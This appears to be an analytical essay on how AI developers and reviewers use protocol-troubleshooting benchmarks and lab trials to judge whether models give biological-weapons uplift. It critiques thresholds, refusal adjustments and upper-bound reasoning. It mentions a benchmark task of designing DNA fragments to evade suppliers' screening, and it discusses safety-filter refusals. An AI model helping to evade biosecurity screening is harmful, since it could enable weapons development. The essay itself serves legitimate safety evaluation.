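The first view is most convincing about locating a protocol. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, people found step-by-step papers more easily than the company had expected, and many novices in the study by Hong and colleagues learned to grow cells from instructions they had found themselves. The exceptions are procedures that only old papers describe. Ananthanarayanan and Thies followed one method through four successive citations, each reading only "as described previously", before they reached a description almost 15 years old. A trained biologist would recognise such a trail and know when to switch to a different source, but a novice may not even know the name of the technique.

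Choosing between protocols is harder than finding one because it depends on knowing which differences matter. Two different heat-shock times look like a contradiction to a novice, or one looks like a mistake, while someone with experience can see that both are reasonable. The cloning results fit this, since novices with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

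Biologists fill gaps in a protocol largely from habit. When one cancer paper left out how to prepare the tumours, the team that repeated the work used its own laboratory's standard approach. Novices have no standard approach, and they often don't notice that anything is missing, as with the student and the ethanol wash. Training doesn't fully remove the problem. The biologists who misread "repeat the extraction" were experienced, and their experience may have made them more confident in the wrong answer.

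Everyone has to adapt protocols, including the professionals who had to change 51 of the 76 they started. Many of those changes became necessary only after something had failed, so nobody could have made them while reading the protocol. At that point, acquiring a protocol overlaps with troubleshooting, and a model that helps with one will probably help with the other.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar distinction for whole projects. She thinks the learning curve may be too steep for people with no background, while civilian biologists start well ahead of them but might still need years. Working in a group helps only if its members can talk freely, which secrecy discourages.

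A model's ability to find documents therefore helps novices most, but they are also the least able to judge or carry out what it finds. Trained biologists gain little from the search and more from help filling gaps in a protocol and adapting it, and they have the bench skills to use that help.

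## How developers use these scores to judge biological risk

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how strict its safeguards should be. Protocol tests are much quicker to run than trials with people. A high score can justify strict safeguards as a precaution, even if nobody has shown that the model would help a real actor. A developer needs a stronger argument to justify weaker safeguards with a low score, because it has to show that the model would help little in practice.

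### Tests, thresholds and conclusions

OpenAI's safety framework has two relevant levels for biology, High and Critical. A model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI hypothesizes in its GPT-6 Astra card that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. It therefore uses four troubleshooting tests, along with outside testing and earlier laboratory trials, to assess whether the model reaches the High level.

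Three of the four tests are the Virology Capabilities Test, open-ended ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Astra passed OpenAI's threshold on each except ProtocolQA. OpenAI wrote the fourth test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published it. It has 60 multiple-choice questions about what people learn only by trying a procedure or by knowing others in the field. Its threshold is 80%, the score experts get if their most common answer to each question counts as their joint answer.

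Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the Gryphon test correctly (63.3%). It refused many of the others, and counting refusals as correct raises the score to 90.0%. On that basis, OpenAI counts three passes out of four and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High. It says further laboratory trials may change this conclusion.

GPT-Rosalind-6, a later biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, provides a check on the adjustment for refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as Astra but refuses less. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 47 questions correctly on the Gryphon test (78.3%), one short of the threshold. Counting its refusals as correct raises the total to 51 (85.0%).

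Astra's adjusted score of 54 questions was therefore probably slightly too high, since the same weights reached only 51 even with every remaining refusal counted as correct. The pass still looks sound, because Rosalind-6 needed only one more correct answer from the four questions that separate its two scores, and random guessing among four options would get at least one of them right 68% of the time.

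OpenAI said in September that it was considering retiring TroubleshootingBench, but its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still includes that test and open-ended ProtocolQA. OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) keeps separate tests for the High and Critical levels. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models' results on the High tests were slightly worse than before, and that OpenAI again rated the models High. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump. Small changes in these scores evidently no longer affect OpenAI's decision.

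Anthropic has moved further from protocol tests. In 2025, it ran LAB-Bench on Claude Opus 4 along with uplift trials, red-teaming (in which specialists try to draw out harmful help) and virology tasks. It could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its third safety level covers, so it released the model with that level's safeguards. According to MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company now treats several models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. In that assessment, Anthropic therefore considered whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

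Anthropic learns little about biological risk from a model's ability to find a planted error in a routine protocol. *Section 2*, which summarizes part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis than before on whether a model passes or fails a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

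Meta used its protocol tests to assess whether Code World Model would give people more capability than the models they could already download. The model scored below the human baselines, and on BioLP-bench it also scored below gpt-oss-120b. Meta concluded that Code World Model posed no additional frontier risk. This reasoning needs only a fair comparison between models, so it avoids many of the difficulties with expert baselines. But each release becomes part of the comparison for the next, so small increases in capability could add up to a large one.

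xAI's recent scores on open-ended ProtocolQA are hard to translate into a level of risk, because the company gives no human baseline for them.

### The upper-bound argument

In a supplied-protocol test, the tester finds a protocol, checks that the original works and tells the model that something is wrong. In practice, the model or its user would have to do this first. A model that does very badly with these steps done for it should do even worse without them, so its score is an upper bound on how often it could provide this kind of help to a real actor.

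The argument has three steps:

P(actor succeeds) ≤ P(model supplies the skill in practice) ≤ P(model supplies it when given a good protocol) ≈ test score

Each step depends on a condition:

1. The harm requires the tested skill, and the actor can't get it from anywhere except the model. Otherwise the actor might succeed even if the model lacks the skill.
2. The supplied document is at least as good as the one the actor would have.
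3. The tester ran the model at full strength, with suitable tools, enough time to reason and no refusals, on questions no harder than the problems an actor would face.

The argument is strongest in cases like heat-shock transformation. If a model has all ten steps of the protocol and still can't explain why the plates are empty, it is unlikely to help someone who has only a two-line summary from a methods section.

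Even when all three conditions hold, the upper bound is reassuring only if the score is low. Astra scored 41.4% on open-ended ProtocolQA, which is below OpenAI's 54% threshold but about as good as the median specialist. Having such a specialist check a protocol would help a novice, so Astra's score rules out very little as an upper bound. A threshold set at the 80th percentile of specialists is therefore a poor way to separate models that could help a novice from models that couldn't.

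### Where the conditions fail

The first condition fails when an actor needs help with something other than errors in the text. Suppose 100 novices use the supplier's sheet for heat-shock transformation and get no colonies. Ten miscopied a step. The other 90 copied the sheet correctly but used old cells, the wrong plates or a faulty water bath. If a model can find 40% of the copying errors and 70% of the other problems, it helps 4 + 63 = 67 people. The model would score only 40% on a test limited to copying errors, so that score is not an upper bound on the help it gives.

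The second condition is doubtful for any test with planted errors because, as Ho and Berg object, an actor may have an intact copy of the protocol.

The third condition is the hardest to establish, because testers can never be sure they have found the best way to use a model. OpenAI warns that its evaluations are a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might reveal more. That lower bound can serve as an upper bound on risk only if the gap between measured and true ability is small. Counting refusals as correct closes only part of that gap.

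Smaller choices in testing also affect scores. Infobae reports that in October 2026 OpenAI lowered Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the comparison models had not. Refusals can also change quickly. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate safety filters off, rarely refused one sensitive task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every time.

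Most tests also score single answers, but someone at the bench can try a suggestion, see that it fails and ask again. If a model had an independent 41% chance of being right each time, five attempts would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. The true figure would be lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and each attempt takes time and uses up materials. But a model that scores 41% could still help more than 41% of people find a solution.

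Astra passed the experts' threshold on TroubleshootingBench but not on ProtocolQA, even though ProtocolQA's errors are egregious and TroubleshootingBench's are subtler. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but this is some evidence that their assumed order of difficulty is also wrong. A developer who had run only ProtocolQA would have been wrong to infer that Astra would miss the threshold on TroubleshootingBench too.

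Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model would help someone who has no protocol. A model that corrects an altered heat-shock temperature can recognise a bad value in a nearly complete procedure, but it may not be able to choose the right protocol for a particular strain or write a new one without making a similar mistake.

A score near the expert baseline is the least informative. With 108 questions, a score of 54% has a margin of error of about nine points, and OpenAI's threshold comes from only 19 specialists. A model that scores 50% could therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than the threshold. Either way, its score would be too high for the upper-bound argument to be very reassuring, and it still would not show whether the model could obtain the protocol.

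### The o1-preview report

OpenAI relied on tests of this kind in September 2024, when it released o1-preview. The company rated the model's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as medium, up from low for GPT-4o. A medium rating meant the model could help experts, while a high rating would have meant it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create such a threat. OpenAI said o1-preview fell short of a high rating because creating a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model couldn't replace.

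Luca Righetti, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the evidence for that claim. OpenAI was developing a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before it had results, citing three multiple-choice tests instead. Applying the upper-bound argument, Righetti argued that such a test can rule out a dangerous ability only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails it.

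| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Probably, since the protocols are basic and the answers are on a list | No, it scored 81% and experts scored 79% |
| Gryphon test of tacit knowledge | Unclear, since some questions are obscure even to biologists | Unclear, since it scored 69% and OpenAI gave no expert score |
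| Cloning Scenarios | No, experts need special software and up to an hour per question | Partly, it scored 39%, experts scored 60% and guessing gives 20% |

None of the three tests met both requirements. ProtocolQA was the easiest, and a clear failure on it would have been good evidence that the model couldn't help a novice. But o1-preview matched the experts, who could search the internet. On Cloning Scenarios, which covers multi-step procedures for copying and combining DNA, the model did clearly worse than the experts. That result is less reassuring, because someone might create a threat without solving problems that difficult, or without any cloning at all.

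OpenAI has since published the expert consensus baseline for the Gryphon test, which is 80%, 11 points above o1-preview's 69%. This only partly answers Righetti's objection. If the test had 60 questions then, as it does now, o1-preview's score has a margin of error of about 12 points, roughly the size of the gap. A consensus of experts also usually does better than a typical expert, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

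Righetti's other worry was that the model worked alone and without specialist software. An earlier OpenAI exercise with long written questions suggested that pairing the model with a person might make a large difference. Novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored about 0% in a later report. He cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking between the two reports. For software, he cited a pilot study in which the US AI Safety Institute gave DNA tools to o1-preview and other models and saw no clear effect on the cloning questions.

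Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell from these tests whether o1-preview was high-risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could. He also gave the company credit for publishing enough detail for others to check. His employer had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, so he had no obvious reason to belittle them.

His criticism of the reasoning holds up well, although OpenAI's conclusion was probably right. Hong and colleagues later gave novices stronger models in a real laboratory, and the benefit was modest at most. OpenAI could not have known that in 2024, and a score equal to the experts' on the easiest of three tests was, if anything, evidence against its conclusion.

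### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

A wrong conclusion would have mattered more for gpt-oss-120b, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Before releasing the model in 2025, OpenAI trained it further on inserted errors and the other biology tasks described earlier, to see whether a malicious actor could raise it to the High level. OpenAI concluded that the trained model did not reach that level. METR reviewed the method and published its account that October.

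METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was close to the High level, had exceeded the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so it looked as if this one test might determine whether a model counted as High.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested all the models |
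| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change when the model gets more computing power to answer | Published this for one test |
| State how much computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Defined the assumed attacker in its paper |
| Report refusals before and after the extra training, and separate them from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, and described the training |
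| Give clear criteria for the High level, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Said that ProtocolQA measures error detection that its other tests could not, but published no criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. Of all 17, it counts eight as implemented, whereas OpenAI claims nine in its model card. OpenAI may be including the partly addressed one.

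The first, second, third and fifth recommendations mostly help meet the condition that the tester runs the model at full strength. For example, if a model still does badly after extra training on inserted errors, which is almost the same task as the test, unfamiliarity with the format probably isn't the reason, and the low score is better evidence of a real limit.

The sixth recommendation concerns whether causing the harm requires the tested skill, and OpenAI's answer is incomplete. OpenAI explains what ProtocolQA adds to the other tests, but not why an actor with an intact protocol would need a model to detect planted errors. This leaves the first step of the upper-bound argument unsupported.

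When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for High, registered in advance, but did not share them. It had earlier described its decision as holistic, also taking into account threat models and safeguards. METR would prefer that developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same for every model. As a compromise, a developer could update its thresholds regularly if it shared them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

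The card for Astra partly addresses this by giving an indicative threshold for each test, but it leaves unclear how OpenAI combines the results. Astra passed three of four tests and missed ProtocolQA, as o3 had, but OpenAI treated only Astra as High. The different conclusions may be reasonable, because the sets of tests differ and METR notes that o3 also scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced later. Still, they show that ProtocolQA no longer has the deciding role that METR saw for it.

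OpenAI accepted only recommendations from METR's review that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and a confidential draft.

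### Tests that cover several stages

One response to the weaknesses of single-skill tests is to test more of the process. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, argue that a benchmark is most informative when its tasks correspond to successive steps on a path to harm. They chose three tasks, in which a model works as an agent with software tools:

- Design short DNA fragments that will join into a longer target sequence.
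- Design fragments that would get past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.
- Write a program that makes a laboratory robot join DNA fragments by Gibson Assembly, a standard technique.

All eight models the team tested beat the median human expert on every task for which they had a score. Several models refused the supplier task outright. On the robot task, two models had perfect scores and the human average was 0.20 out of 1. That gap probably exaggerates the models' advantage in biology, because the nine people who did the task had to write code and some lost marks through programming mistakes. For the fragment task, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool.

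The models did best on methods that are well documented in published literature and worst where no protocol exists. This is some evidence that a model doesn't need a supplied protocol for common techniques. The robot task names the technique and gives the model web search, so the model can look up or remember the rest.

However, ABC-Bench does not run its tasks as a chain. Each task starts with inputs from the tester, so a flawed fragment design doesn't affect the robot task. Multiplying the scores doesn't reliably give the chance of completing both tasks, because the tasks give partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 on fragment design and 0.51 on the robot task, which multiply to 49%. But a score of 0.96 could mean that most designs were perfect or that many had one small fault. If that fault would make the experiment fail, the true chance would be much lower than 49%.

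The laboratory check described earlier tested this task by having o4-mini program a real robot. The model did better than in the simulated test, which the upper-bound argument would not predict. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. In the simulation the model often failed to check its own program, whereas in the laboratory it received every error message. The model had the kit maker's instructions, so the check doesn't show how it would have done without a protocol, and three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

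*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a longer test, a simulation by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once the run began.

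The table shows who handles each stage in these tests.

| Stage | Open-ended ProtocolQA | ABC-Bench robot task | ABC-Bench laboratory check | Simulation for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Tester | Tester | Tester | Tester |
| Find a protocol | Tester | Model, for a named technique | Tester | Model designs the experiment |
| Adapt it | Tester | Model | Model | Model |
| Carry it out | Nobody | Software simulation | Robot, with a human assistant | Software simulation |
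| Interpret failure | Model, from a description | Model, if it checks its program | Model, from error messages | Model |
| Correct it | Model, in words | Model, in code | Model, in code | Model |

The simulation requires the model to do the most on its own, and because its stages are connected, an early mistake can spoil later work. But it assumes that the model can use the resources of an advanced facility, and a novice would have nothing like them. Simulated samples may also behave more predictably than living ones. A success would therefore be better evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could automate than of what a novice could do at the bench.

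OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for this test. Expert scores would show whether the model can replace a specialist, but measuring uplift would require a comparison group to do the same task in the same facility without the model, which could take weeks.
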